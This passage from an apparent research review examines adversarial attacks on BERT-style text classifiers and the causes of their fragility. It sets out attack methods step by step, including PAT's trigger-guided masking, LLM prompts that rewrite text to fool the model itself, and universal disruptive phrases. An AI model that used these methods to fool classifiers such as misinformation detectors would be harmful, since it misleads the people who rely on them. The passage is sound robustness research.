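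| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Classifiers built without a pre-trained language model did worse. The accuracy of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, fell from 80.7% to 3.1% on the short reviews and from 89.8% to 0.3% on the long ones. So a classifier can be fragile without language-model pre-training, and BERT's pre-training, if anything, made it a little harder to fool.

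Which words an attacker replaces matters more than how many. Jin and colleagues tested this on the short reviews by replacing words at random positions, changing the same share of the text and still searching for the synonym that hurt the classifier most. BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The classifier evidently relies on a few words in each review, so an attacker who finds them needs to change little else.

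Most of the altered texts were also specific to the model they were made for. When Jin and colleagues gave the LSTM the long reviews that had fooled BERT, it still classified 85.1% of them correctly. The errors carried over more often on sentence pairs, where one of the older networks classified only 54.6% correctly.

### Whether the synonyms keep the meaning

An attack proves little if the new words change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues asked people to label a mix of original and altered texts. The labels for the two versions agreed for 92% of the short reviews altered to fool the LSTM and 85% of the sentence pairs altered to fool BERT. Grammar scores fell only slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 for the reviews.

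Some substitutions don't preserve a sentence's meaning. TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money, because a word's nearest neighbours may match a different sense of the word. When a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, a substitution can also change the correct answer. If the first sentence mentions a running kid, "a kid is running" follows from it but "a girl is running" doesn't, so a classifier is right to change its answer after that swap.

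In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge individual word swaps from four attack methods used on BERT. They combined these judgements with a probabilistic analysis and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. They argue that the attacks succeed by feeding the classifier poor data. A further processing step reduced the success rates of the best attacks to below 5%.

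These results conflict less than they seem to. If each swap has a 50% chance of keeping the meaning, a text with five swaps will keep its meaning only 3% of the time, so figures like Hauser and colleagues' are easy to reach. But for a sentiment classifier, an example is valid if its correct label stays the same, and most of TextFooler's examples meet that standard. BERT erred on about 96% of the sentence pairs it had originally got right. If we exclude 15% of those errors because people changed their answers too, errors remain on about 81% of the pairs.

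A third check gave a result in between. *Double Perturbation* (2021), which tests robustness on texts near the original ones, asked people for the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. Their answers stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and for 71% of the texts on which the attack had worked. So a larger share of the swaps in successful attacks change the sentiment, but they are still a minority.

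### Random typos and word changes

Moradi and Samwald found that fine-tuned models also do worse when the changes are random rather than chosen by an attacker. When they changed one word per question, BERT's score for sorting questions by type fell from 90.4 to between 76 and 79 for most kinds of typo, and to 58.4 when they inserted a common misspelling. On film reviews, one typo lowered the score by an average of 17.4 points.

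Increasing the number of typos from one to four per text raised the average loss on reviews only from 17.4 to 21.3 points. Repeating a word or using the wrong verb form lowered BERT's score on the questions by just one or two points, but substituting synonyms lowered it to 65.7.

The researchers checked the synonym samples by hand. They discarded texts that no longer made sense and corrected labels that no longer fitted, until they had 200 usable samples per task. The errors therefore come from the model rather than from garbled texts or wrong labels, which gives the synonym result some weight.

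They also showed why people need to check automatic word swaps, since nonsense could otherwise be counted as evidence of fragility. They gave 20 people perturbed texts alongside the originals. For typos, repeated words and changed verb forms, the readers judged that 94% of the texts kept their meaning. For deletions, synonyms, negations and reordered words, they judged that only 39% were still meaningful and consistent with the label, while 12% needed a different label and 49% no longer made sense.

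### PAT, an attack built from a prompt

TextFooler takes its synonyms from a fixed list and needs the classifier's output for each one. PAT, an attack by Yang and colleagues, uses a pre-trained model to propose the words instead. They illustrate how it works with the positive review "I like this movie, and watched it on Sunday".

1. PAT hides some of the words, leaving "I like this [MASK], [MASK] watched it on [MASK]". In the experiments it hid 15% of the positions, chosen at random.
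2. It adds a trigger, a sentence that states the wrong label. For a positive review, this is "It is a bad movie".
3. BERT fills in the blanks with the trigger in view, giving "I like this film, we watched it on Friday".
4. A dictionary of antonyms blocks words that would reverse the meaning of the ones they replace.
5. PAT removes the trigger and submits what is left to the classifier.

Yang and colleagues made 50 such prompts per text, each with its own random blanks. PAT generates candidates without using the classifier's outputs, so an attacker can prepare them all in advance. For sentence pairs, the trigger states the wrong relation. If the second sentence follows from the first, for example, PAT puts "is contradictory with:" between them and hides words in the second.

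A longer version of the attack first uses GPT-2, an early model that predicts the next word, to add a clause to the text, and then changes words as before. PAT replaces the final full stop with a comma so that GPT-2 continues the sentence.

In PAT, BERT chooses words that suit both the review and the trigger, so the sentence stays fluent, but the trigger is meant to pull its representation towards the wrong label. This resembles the mispriming in Kassner and Schütze's experiments, where "Prussia?" changed how BERT completed the next sentence, except that PAT deletes the trigger afterwards and keeps only the words it led to. Because the classifier started out with BERT's weights, Yang and colleagues expect it to share BERT's weaknesses. Words that BERT associates with a bad film may therefore push the classifier towards "negative" even if a reader would notice no difference.

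### How well PAT worked

The researchers attacked 200 test texts from each of three datasets. They attacked fine-tuned BERT and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions and uses no pre-trained language model. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | MR, BERT | MR, BiLSTM | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, BiLSTM | SNLI, BERT | SNLI, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, five candidates per word | 48.35% | 69.70% | 82.63% | 86.24% | 69.94% | 75.16% |
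| PAT, words only | 43.02% | 42.04% | 30.27% | 38.46% | 66.29% | 64.85% |
| PAT, added clause | 39.37% | 46.45% | 37.97% | 41.53% | 51.11% | 44.07% |
| Trained PAT, words only | 55.31% | 50.96% | 53.51% | 55.49% | 84.00% | 83.64% |
| Trained PAT, added clause | 57.50% | 59.35% | 52.41% | 50.27% | 75.56% | 55.93% |

Without any search, PAT came close to TextFooler on short texts, but it was far behind on the long IMDB reviews. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the trigger, which is at the start of the text and has little influence on blanks hundreds of words later. Another likely reason is that PAT picks its positions at random. TextFooler was also much weaker when Jin and colleagues tested it with random positions.

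The comparison makes PAT look better than it should, because Yang and colleagues limited TextFooler to five candidate replacements per word. With its usual 50, TextFooler succeeds more than 90% of the time.

The limit also affects a figure offered as evidence of PAT's diversity. On MR, 50.65% of PAT's successes against BERT were on reviews where TextFooler had failed. The percentages fit 39 out of 77 successes, from 179 reviews that BERT had classified correctly. But TextFooler had failed on 51.65% of the reviews, so 50.65% is almost exactly what one would expect if the two attacks succeeded independently. The same holds on IMDB, where TextFooler failed on 17.4% of reviews and 16.1% of PAT's successes were among them. PAT does find errors that synonym search misses, but if TextFooler had succeeded on 90% of the 179 MR reviews, it would have failed on fewer than 18, which could have made up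 at most about 23% of PAT's 77 successes.

PAT's texts had lower average perplexity than TextFooler's (396 against 600 on MR, and 94 against 192 on IMDB), which suggests that they read more naturally. The difference is partly due to PAT's method, which fills blanks with words to which a language model assigns high probability. A few sentences with very high perplexity can also distort an average, so *Double Perturbation* reports medians instead. For example, "that's a cheat" has a perplexity of 395, while "that proves perfect cheat" has one of 6,740.

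### A version trained on known attacks

Yang and colleagues then used fewer than 500 of TextFooler's adversarial examples to improve BERT's attacks. They hid the words TextFooler had changed, added the trigger and trained BERT to predict the replacements. The attack success rate against the BERT classifier rose from 43% to 55% on MR, from 30% to 54% on IMDB and from 66% to 84% on SNLI. The texts became less natural, and perplexity on MR rose to 590, nearly the same as TextFooler's.

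Training BERT on TextFooler's successful attacks makes PAT more useful as an attack but less useful as evidence about pre-training, because BERT's predictions no longer reflect only what it learned from ordinary text.

### What the altered texts look like

Some of PAT's examples expose plain mistakes. One review called a film "predictable in the reassuring manner of a beautifully sung holiday carol". GPT-2 added a clause calling it one of the funniest films the reviewer had seen, and PAT changed "funniest" to "best" and "holiday" to "Christmas". The classifier labelled the result negative, although it is clearly positive.

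*A prompt-based approach to adversarial example generation and robustness enhancement* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, gives an example from a long review of a film that the reviewer loves for being awful. PAT changed "however" to "yes", added a "but" and turned a full stop into a comma, and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. The review is full of words such as "rubbish" and "crap", so the classifier may already have been close to the borderline, but none of the three changes affects whether the reviewer liked the film.

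Other examples are poor English. In a sentence saying that a film should have "been fleshed out a little more", PAT changed the quoted words to "been thinking going a little more". It also changed "A man is riding a motorcycle" to "A young, riding a motorcycle", and counted this as a success because the classifier changed its answer, although the right answer for that fragment is unclear.

The 2022 paper reports no human check of whether the texts kept their meaning or labels. The antonym dictionary offers some protection, but only against substitutions of antonyms. In the illustration, "Sunday" became "Friday", which is harmless in a film review but would not be in a news report.

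*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, similar attack. It also takes replacement words from a masked model, RoBERTa, and searches for the combination that will fool the classifier. The paper reports success rates above 99%, and the altered texts scored as similar to the originals on automatic measures. But human judges found that only 7% of the texts in their sample had kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense.

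Fazla and colleagues suspect that the masked model largely causes the changed meanings, because it proposes words that fit the context even if they don't mean the same as the original. They blame much of the nonsense on allowing words to be deleted, which PAT doesn't do. The sample also came entirely from a fact-checking task, where small changes of meaning matter more than in film reviews, and nearly all of it targeted a classifier already hardened against attacks. The 7% therefore doesn't carry over to PAT, but it does show that fluent text and a high similarity score cannot replace a human check.

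Attacks published in 2026 still have this problem. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check texts that five attacks had produced against BERT under a small query limit. On MR, GPT-4o judged that between 61% and 66% of the texts kept their original label and that between 28% and 38% were fluent.

### Is the flaw inherited?

The main version of PAT succeeded about as often against the BiLSTM as against BERT on MR (42.04% and 43.02%) and SNLI, and more often against the BiLSTM on IMDB. These results are unexpected if PAT works by exposing flaws that a classifier inherits from BERT, because it should then do better against classifiers fine-tuned from BERT than against other models.

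Yang and colleagues see the transfer of PAT's examples to other models as a strength. But the transfer to a BiLSTM is a problem for the claim that fine-tuned classifiers inherit their vulnerability from the pre-trained model, because the BiLSTM has none of BERT's weights. A simpler explanation is that both classifiers learned similar shortcuts from the same labelled reviews, and that PAT's rewritten texts disrupt those shortcuts in any model that relies on them.

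This evidence is not decisive, for two reasons. First, the BiLSTM used pre-trained word vectors, which come from statistics on which words occur together in large amounts of text, so it may have acquired some of the same associations as BERT. Second, BERT looks much weaker in one row of the table. When the trained version of PAT added a clause to SNLI sentences, it succeeded 75.56% of the time against BERT and 55.93% against the BiLSTM, a gap too large to be chance. But that version had learned from TextFooler's examples, which makes the gap harder to interpret.

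The journal version adds two more pre-trained models, RoBERTa and BART, and the results are mixed. On MR, PAT succeeded against them 55.00% and 58.75% of the time, well above its rate against the BiLSTM. But on IMDB it succeeded only 26.23% and 29.07% of the time, well below its rate against the BiLSTM.

The 2022 paper also lacks a control without a trigger. Nobody can tell from it how many labels would have flipped if BERT had filled in the same blanks without being told that the film was bad. The number could be substantial, because PAT makes 50 attempts per text and, as far as one can tell, needs only one to work. Suppose that each attempt had a 1.1% chance of flipping the label, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success would then be

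$$1 - (1 - 0.011)^{50} \approx 0.42$$

which is about what PAT achieved on MR. Real attempts are not independent, and some reviews are much easier to flip than others, but the sum shows how a small rate of accidental errors can add up to a respectable attack.

Other attacks confirm that a masked model can supply damaging words without a trigger. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes CLARE, a 2021 attack in which RoBERTa fills the blanks and the attacker keeps words that fit the context and lower the classifier's confidence in the right label. BERT-Attack, which gets its words from BERT, succeeded 48.96% of the time on MR in the journal version's tables, slightly more often than PAT. Both methods query the classifier during the attack, so they can't show what PAT's trigger adds either.

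Some evidence points the other way. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) masks and refills words without any trigger to detect adversarial texts. The method relies on classifiers reacting differently to refilled versions of normal and adversarial texts. If normal texts are more stable, then an ordinary refill seldom flips their label, and the trigger may contribute to the attack's success. But an ordinary refill could easily still flip the label one time in a hundred, and 50 attempts could then be enough to flip it without the trigger.

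Yang and colleagues did compare four pairs of triggers, all of which stated the wrong label.

| Wording of the trigger | Missing word for negative reviews | Missing word for positive reviews | Success on MR against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a … movie. | good | bad | 43.02% |
| It is a … movie. | funny | boring | 37.43% |
| I … the movie so much. | like | hate | 35.71% |
| I think it is … | funny | boring | 34.64% |

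The best and worst triggers differ by about 15 reviews, and some of that gap may be due to which words PAT happened to hide. If the rest comes from the triggers' wording, PAT is itself sensitive to small changes in wording, the weakness it is meant to expose, since triggers with nearly the same meaning give different results. A success rate of 43% doesn't measure the size of BERT's flaw, because another wording would have given 35%.

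This kind of sensitivity varies a lot between prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) shuffled the words of prompts for judging sentence pairs. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 68.3% to 54.2% with prompts that a search program had written, but only from 95.1% to 92.7% with handwritten prompts. However, the handwritten prompts had an advantage because the researchers had fine-tuned the model to work with them, while the search program had changed only the prompt.

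### Phrases that disrupt a pre-trained model

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, tested more directly whether fine-tuned classifiers inherit weaknesses from the pre-trained model. They used ordinary text to search for short phrases that made a pre-trained RoBERTa worse at predicting hidden words, without using the classifiers they meant to attack or those classifiers' training data. They then inserted the phrases into the inputs of classifiers fine-tuned from the same model.

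Some of these classifiers were prompt-based, meaning they had learned their task by filling in a blank, mostly from 16 examples per label. The most effective set of phrases made them fail on 49.9% of the inputs they had got right, averaged over six tasks that included sentiment and fake news. Random words of the same length made them fail on about 18%. A weakness found in the pre-trained model had therefore survived fine-tuning, as Yang and colleagues' argument requires.

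Xu and colleagues ran a separate search for conventional classifiers, which have a new output layer. They looked for phrases that would most disturb the hidden state that such a classifier uses to make its prediction. These phrases worked 9.3% of the time on average, barely more often than random words at 7.0%.

They attribute this to how much each kind of fine-tuning changes the model. A prompt-based classifier still predicts words, as the model did in pre-training, so it keeps much of its earlier behaviour. Conventional fine-tuning drastically changes the hidden state that the output layer uses, so a phrase chosen to disturb the old state has little effect on the new one. Consistent with this, the phrases became less effective against prompt-based classifiers as the number of training examples grew.

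Yang and colleagues attacked a conventional BERT classifier, a kind in which Xu and colleagues found almost no inherited vulnerability. That doesn't refute the case for PAT, because the attacks differ. Xu and colleagues used the same few phrases on every input, whereas PAT rewrites each text separately, and failing to find a phrase that works is weaker evidence than finding one. Still, the inherited-flaw argument has good support for classifiers that work by filling in blanks, but little so far for conventional classifiers, on which Yang and colleagues based it.

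Even prompt-based classifiers can withstand some changes. Ishibashi and colleagues edited sentence pairs by hand without changing the correct answer, and found that both kinds of prompt were fairly robust to the edits. Xu and colleagues' phrases are rare, adversarial inputs, and a filter that deleted out-of-place words blocked many of them, though it also reduced accuracy somewhat on normal texts.

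### Adversarial text from large language models

Newer models can follow written instructions, so an attacker no longer has to hide words and steer the replacements with a trigger. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) introduced PromptAttack, which gives a model a text and its correct label, with instructions to rewrite the text so that it keeps its meaning but the model itself would misclassify it. The prompt also suggests changes to characters, words or whole sentences. The attack succeeded much more often against Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than two existing collections of adversarial texts did, and adding an emoji was sometimes enough to mislead GPT-3.5.

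Here the same model writes the text and then gets it wrong, with no classifier in between that might have learned its own shortcuts. This removes one of the doubts about PAT, but it doesn't show that the model uses special access to its own weaknesses. Testing that would require comparing how often the model is fooled by its own texts and by those of an unrelated model, much as the BiLSTM served as a comparison for PAT.

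*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) targets large models that classify texts from an instruction alone, without training on the task. If an altered text keeps its meaning but fools such a model, the error can't come from training on labelled examples of that task.

Large models can also change much more of a text without changing the correct answer. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) uses a model to rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone, with instructions to leave every fact unchanged. A false article should still be false after the rewrite, so a detector that classifies it differently has reacted to the tone. For a sentiment classifier, the same rewrite would change the correct answer.

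Whether the facts stay the same depends on how well the model follows the instruction, a question that PAT's evaluation also left open. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) combines TextFooler's trial and error with the fluency of a large model. Three models were instructed to rewrite statements without changing their meaning, and each new prompt included the earlier attempts and the classifier's response to them. Nobody edited or selected the results, but human raters judged them afterwards.

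## Does fragility follow the training data and the splitting of words?

Synonym attacks tend to introduce uncommon words, and typos create strings that edited text rarely contains. A model may do worse on such input because the wording is rare in its training text, or because the tokenizer cuts an altered word into pieces that the model has seldom seen in that order. BERT failed on Kassner and Schütze's artificial language even though negated sentences were as common as affirmative ones, which suggested that rarity isn't the only cause. But that corpus was tiny, and other researchers have tested both explanations on real text.

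### Memorised sentences

A model that only memorised sentences would answer correctly for wordings in its training text and fail on the rest. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), using 32 masked models whose training text they could search. They compared wordings of the same ParaRel fact that did and did not occur in that text, adjusting for how often the subject and the answer appeared together. Training on the exact sentence raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points for the smaller BERT and 4 for BERT-large. Since BERT-large gives conflicting answers to 39% of ParaRel's pairs of wordings, memorised sentences can explain only a small part of this inconsistency.

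Associations between words mattered more. BERT-large was 9 points more likely to predict a word if it was the one that appeared most often with the template, and 20 points more likely if it was the one that appeared most often with the subject. Answering from the subject alone should make a model less fragile, because it gives the same answer, right or wrong, to every wording, while answering from the template should make it more fragile, because its answer changes when the template changes.

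Elazar and colleagues present these figures as causal effects, but they estimated them from already trained models, without retraining BERT on altered text. The estimates hold only if they accounted for everything that influences both the word counts and the predictions. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

### Rare words in attacks

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compared the words that four attacks removed from film reviews with the words they put in. The table shows how often these words typically appear in the classifier's labelled training set (the exponential of the average logarithm of their counts). The classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, labelled 93.4% of long reviews correctly before the attacks. PWWS, in the last row, ranks words by importance and tries their dictionary synonyms.

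| Attack | Count of replaced words | Count of substitutes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions, random synonym | 2,000 | 30 | 87.3% |
| Random positions, most damaging synonym | 2,000 | 37 | 41.5% |
| Alzantot and colleagues' attack | 670 | 40 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 990 | 81 | 41.0% |

All four attacks replace words with much rarer ones, but the first two rows show that rarity alone does little damage. Both attacks replace words at random positions with synonyms from the same dictionary, and their substitutes are about equally rare. The second does far more harm only because it picks the synonym that most lowers the classifier's confidence. Attacks may end up with rare words simply because most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself.

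Mozes and colleagues also built a defence that replaces each rare word with its most frequent near-synonym. It raised accuracy after the PWWS attack from 41.0% to 75.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered long reviews by only 0.2 points. This is limited evidence for the frequency explanation, because the defence also removes the particular words that the attack chose, so it would help regardless of why those words were harmful. In one example, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the defence restored "smart" and "sweet". The substitutes are insulting as well as rare, so their meaning could also have misled the model.

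A fairer test would allow only substitutes as common as the originals. The researchers tried this in preliminary experiments, and the attacks became much weaker. That fits the frequency explanation, but the restriction also left fewer candidates, which weakens any attack. Because the counts come from the labelled reviews, they also don't show how rare the words were in RoBERTa's pre-training text.

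*Adam's Law* (2026) applies the frequency idea to large language models. It recommends choosing, among paraphrases with the same meaning, the one with the most frequent words, and scores a sentence of $K$ words by the geometric mean of their frequencies:

$$\text{sfreq}(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \text{wfreq}(x_k)\right)^{1/K}$$

The formula doesn't account for word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same score. It therefore can't detect when a common word appears in an unexpected place.

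### How expected a prompt is

Perplexity does take order into account, because it depends on how probable each token is after the ones before it. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) used it in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* to study why similar prompts give different results. OPT, a next-word model with 175 billion weights, sorted news stories by topic with 40.9% accuracy when the prompt was "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% when it was "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

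The researchers first searched OPT's training data for their 108 prompts for this task, but found only nine, too few to analyse. They used perplexity instead, assuming that a model predicts a phrase better, and so gives it lower perplexity, if its training data contained many similar phrases. For each task, they wrote a few prompts by hand and used automatic paraphrasing and translation to produce about 100 or more. They then measured each prompt's average perplexity over 1,000 inputs. In the table, a negative correlation means that prompts with lower perplexity tended to produce more accurate results. Bloom is a multilingual model of about the same size as OPT.

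| Task | OPT | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical or not | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

The explanation works well for some tasks and hardly at all for others. For OPT, perplexity predicts 59% of the variation in accuracy on AG News but only 4% on Newspop (the squared correlations), although both tasks involve sorting news.

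Even a strong correlation between perplexity and performance may reflect something else about the prompts. In tests of word translation, prompts that put the words in quotation marks had both lower perplexity and better scores. OPT's correlations for nine languages ranged from −0.44 to −0.48 over all prompts, but only from −0.28 to −0.38 among prompts with quotation marks, so the quotation marks accounted for part of the effect. The better AG News prompt also describes the task more precisely, since a list of labels follows it. Prompt length was not responsible, as Gonen and colleagues found only weak correlations between length and performance.

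Familiarity alone does not seem to determine which prompts work best. On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten most familiar prompts (those with the lowest perplexity), but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones.

### Separating true statements from false ones

A model that fails on an unfamiliar prompt may have misread the task. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still distinguish true statements from false ones when the wording becomes less familiar. They used ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some of the statements came from True-False, a dataset of simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. They made the rest by joining questions to right or wrong answers from the exam-style benchmark MMLU, OpenBookQA, which requires some reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which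 covers common misconceptions.

They used three methods to separate true statements from false ones. The first, a linear probe, is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state at the statement's last token. The second, a non-linear probe, is a small neural network that reads the same hidden state. The third, P(True), gives the model six worked examples, asks it whether the statement is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two answers. Each method's score, called AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

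Haller and colleagues made one to five typos per statement, inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, or put the words in the order Yoda from *Star Wars* would use ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated the statements and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. Negation and translation are larger changes, since negation reverses whether a statement is true and translation replaces nearly every word. They trained new probes for each altered version of a dataset, so a lower score could not be due to a probe having learned only from clean text.

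They measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives the three tokens of a statement probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is $0.01^{-1/3}$, or about 4.6. If a typo lowers the last probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 21.5. One surprising token can therefore dominate the perplexity of a short statement.

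Each version of a dataset then gives one point on a graph, with average perplexity on the horizontal axis and AUC on the vertical. The slope of the best-fitting line measures robustness. A slope of zero means separability does not depend on familiarity, and a steep negative slope means it falls quickly as statements become less familiar. The paper calls the slopes standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor cannot go below −1, and some of these are lower, down to −5.30, so their signs are easier to interpret than their sizes.

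With Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), all three methods scored at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. Separability fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of about −0.45 for both probes and −0.64 for P(True). It also fell on the other three datasets. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, but the smaller Gemma 3 model's slopes for the non-linear probe were within one standard error of zero on every dataset.

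Separability also declined on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 had answered correctly. It started higher on these questions but fell at least as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 for the non-linear probe, compared with −0.53 for all questions. A correct answer to the original question therefore does not show that the model can still recognise the fact in altered text.

It is harder to say whether unfamiliarity causes the decline. Five typos raise perplexity more than one does, but they also damage more words. For an OLMo model, whose training text is public, the researchers counted how often each six-token sequence in the statements occurred there. Perplexity was lower where these counts were higher (a correlation of −0.69), which supports using perplexity as a measure of familiarity. But a typo disrupts every six-token sequence that contains it, so the counts depend on the number of edits too.

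Translating the statements sharply lowered separability without measurably raising perplexity, which is evidence that familiarity is not the only cause. Translation errors may explain some of that loss. The probes also used only the last token's hidden state, from whichever layer had worked best on the original statements, so the distinction might still be present elsewhere in the network.

Negation did not change the perplexity or the probes' scores, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the hidden states are robust to it. Their experiment cannot establish this, because negating every statement reverses every label, and a probe trained on the negated statements learns the reversed labels. The probe would separate the statements just as well if the model ignored the "not" entirely. P(True) has no training step that could correct for the reversal, and its score did drop, which is consistent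 with the trouble models have with negation in other tests.

### Well-covered topics

If unfamiliar wording is the problem, a model should be more robust on topics that its training text covers well. Haller and colleagues compared the robustness of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) across MMLU topics, taking low perplexity as a sign of good coverage. The model was not more robust on better-covered topics, and on some of them it was much less robust.

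| Topic | Average length | Perplexity | AUC on original text | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school US history | 215.0 | 6.3 | 0.81 | −1.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 19.0 | 11.5 | 0.85 | −0.93 |
| Medical genetics | 18.6 | 11.6 | 0.84 | −1.03 |
| US foreign policy | 21.8 | 14.1 | 0.85 | −0.61 |
| Electrical engineering | 18.6 | 19.3 | 0.64 | −0.20 |

Length may explain why history does so badly. A long passage gives the model more context, which lowers perplexity, and has room for more stray punctuation. But the four topics with short questions show a similar trend.

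Much of that trend could come from how the slope is calculated. Electrical engineering starts only 0.14 above chance, while medical genetics starts 0.34 above it and so can fall 2.4 times as far before reaching chance. An edit that halves the probability of every token also doubles the perplexity, from 11.6 to 23.2 for medical genetics and from 19.3 to 38.6 for electrical engineering. The second increase is 1.7 times as large, which makes the slope for electrical engineering flatter by the same factor. Together, these two effects would make the slope for medical genetics about four times as steep as the one for electrical engineering, and the reported slope is about five times as steep. This calculation assumes that the edits affect both topics equally and that the slopes include no correction for the spread of perplexity. If it is roughly right, the comparison provides little evidence about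 whether coverage helps.

### More pre-training text

Comparing models trained on different amounts of text is a more direct test. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) took RoBERTa models pre-trained on 1 million to about 30 billion tokens and fine-tuned them all on the same reasoning examples. Many of these examples ask whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For instance, if a woman throws a bowling ball, the sentence "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first" makes it less likely that she is getting a strike. Paid workers paraphrased such sentences, and one of the researchers checked every paraphrase.

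Their measure counts two paraphrases as consistent if the model gets both right or both wrong. If $\theta$ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, consistency is the average over all problems of

$$\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2$$

A model that gets 80% of each problem's paraphrases right scores 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. An equally accurate model scores 1 if it gets all the paraphrases right on 80% of problems and all of them wrong on the rest.

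Consistency rose with each increase in pre-training text, steeply up to 100 million tokens and slowly after that. Accuracy rose too, and a model that is nearly always right can rarely be inconsistent. Srikanth and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the variation in correctness was due to phrasing. That share fell until about 100 million tokens and then levelled off, so the later gains in consistency were roughly what the gains in accuracy alone would produce.

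This is stronger evidence than a comparison of topics, because the models differed almost only in the amount of training text. The one exception is the model trained on 1 million tokens, which was also smaller, with 45 million weights instead of 125 million. But the steady rise may depend on fine-tuning. On ParaRel, which uses models without fine-tuning, RoBERTa's consistency fell before it rose over a similar range of training sizes.

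These results are compatible with those of Haller and colleagues. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that more text of all kinds may teach a model that "got a discount" and "saved 10% with a coupon" mean much the same thing, while more text about one topic may add facts but no new ways to phrase them.

### How a typo changes a word's tokens

The other explanation concerns the tokenizer. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, introduced CoLeS, a test of which kinds of broken-up words a model can still interpret correctly. They took adjectives that express sentiment and either made one typo in the middle of each or used versions with repeated letters from 1.6 million tweets.

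They then measured the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the original and altered words, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. They also trained a classifier to label words as positive or negative, and tested it on altered versions of words it had labelled correctly. The examples below illustrate the types of damage, and the figures are BERT's averages for each type.

| Original tokens | Altered tokens | Damage | Similarity | Accuracy |
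|---|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | ta, aa, sty | Single token lost | 0.29 | 56% |
| s, tun | stu, nn | All of several tokens lost | 0.41 | 65% |
| effect, iveness | efe, ect, iveness | Some tokens lost | 0.58 | 80% |
| ins, ub, stan, tial | ins, u, ub, stan, tial | Token added inside | 0.59 | 74% |
| hil, ario, us | hil, ario, us, s, s | Tokens added at the end | 0.70 | 91% |

Misspelled words that had lost all their original tokens were less similar to the originals than the word "the" was, which had a similarity of 0.69. In half of the cases, a single typo left BERT with none of the word's original tokens. When only some tokens were lost, the meaning survived better if a large piece remained, such as "upset" in "upsetting".

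Extra tokens also did harm. Li and colleagues found 23 words with at least three altered versions that repeated the same extra token, such as "amazing" with more and more g's. For 17 of them, similarity fell steadily as the number of extra tokens rose.

The test cannot separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the spelling, because a word with more extra tokens also has more extra letters. It also shows each word alone, whereas the surrounding sentence would often make the intended word obvious.

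### The same text split differently

A tokenizer normally splits a text in only one way, but its vocabulary usually allows others. For example, "probable" can be a single token or "prob" followed by "able". Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, used these alternative splits, called retokenizations, to change a prompt's tokens without changing its text, so any change in the model's output must come from the split.

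They gave programming prompts, split into tokens differently from usual, to versions of OLMo 2 (7 billion weights) saved at different points in pre-training. For each prompt, they measured how far the new split moved the last token's hidden state from its usual position. As training went on, this shift shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. The last layer only rescales the output of the one before it, so its distances are hard to compare with those in other layers. Although the model trained on only one way of splitting each text, it learned to treat different splits of a word much alike, partly through components that reassemble words from fragments.

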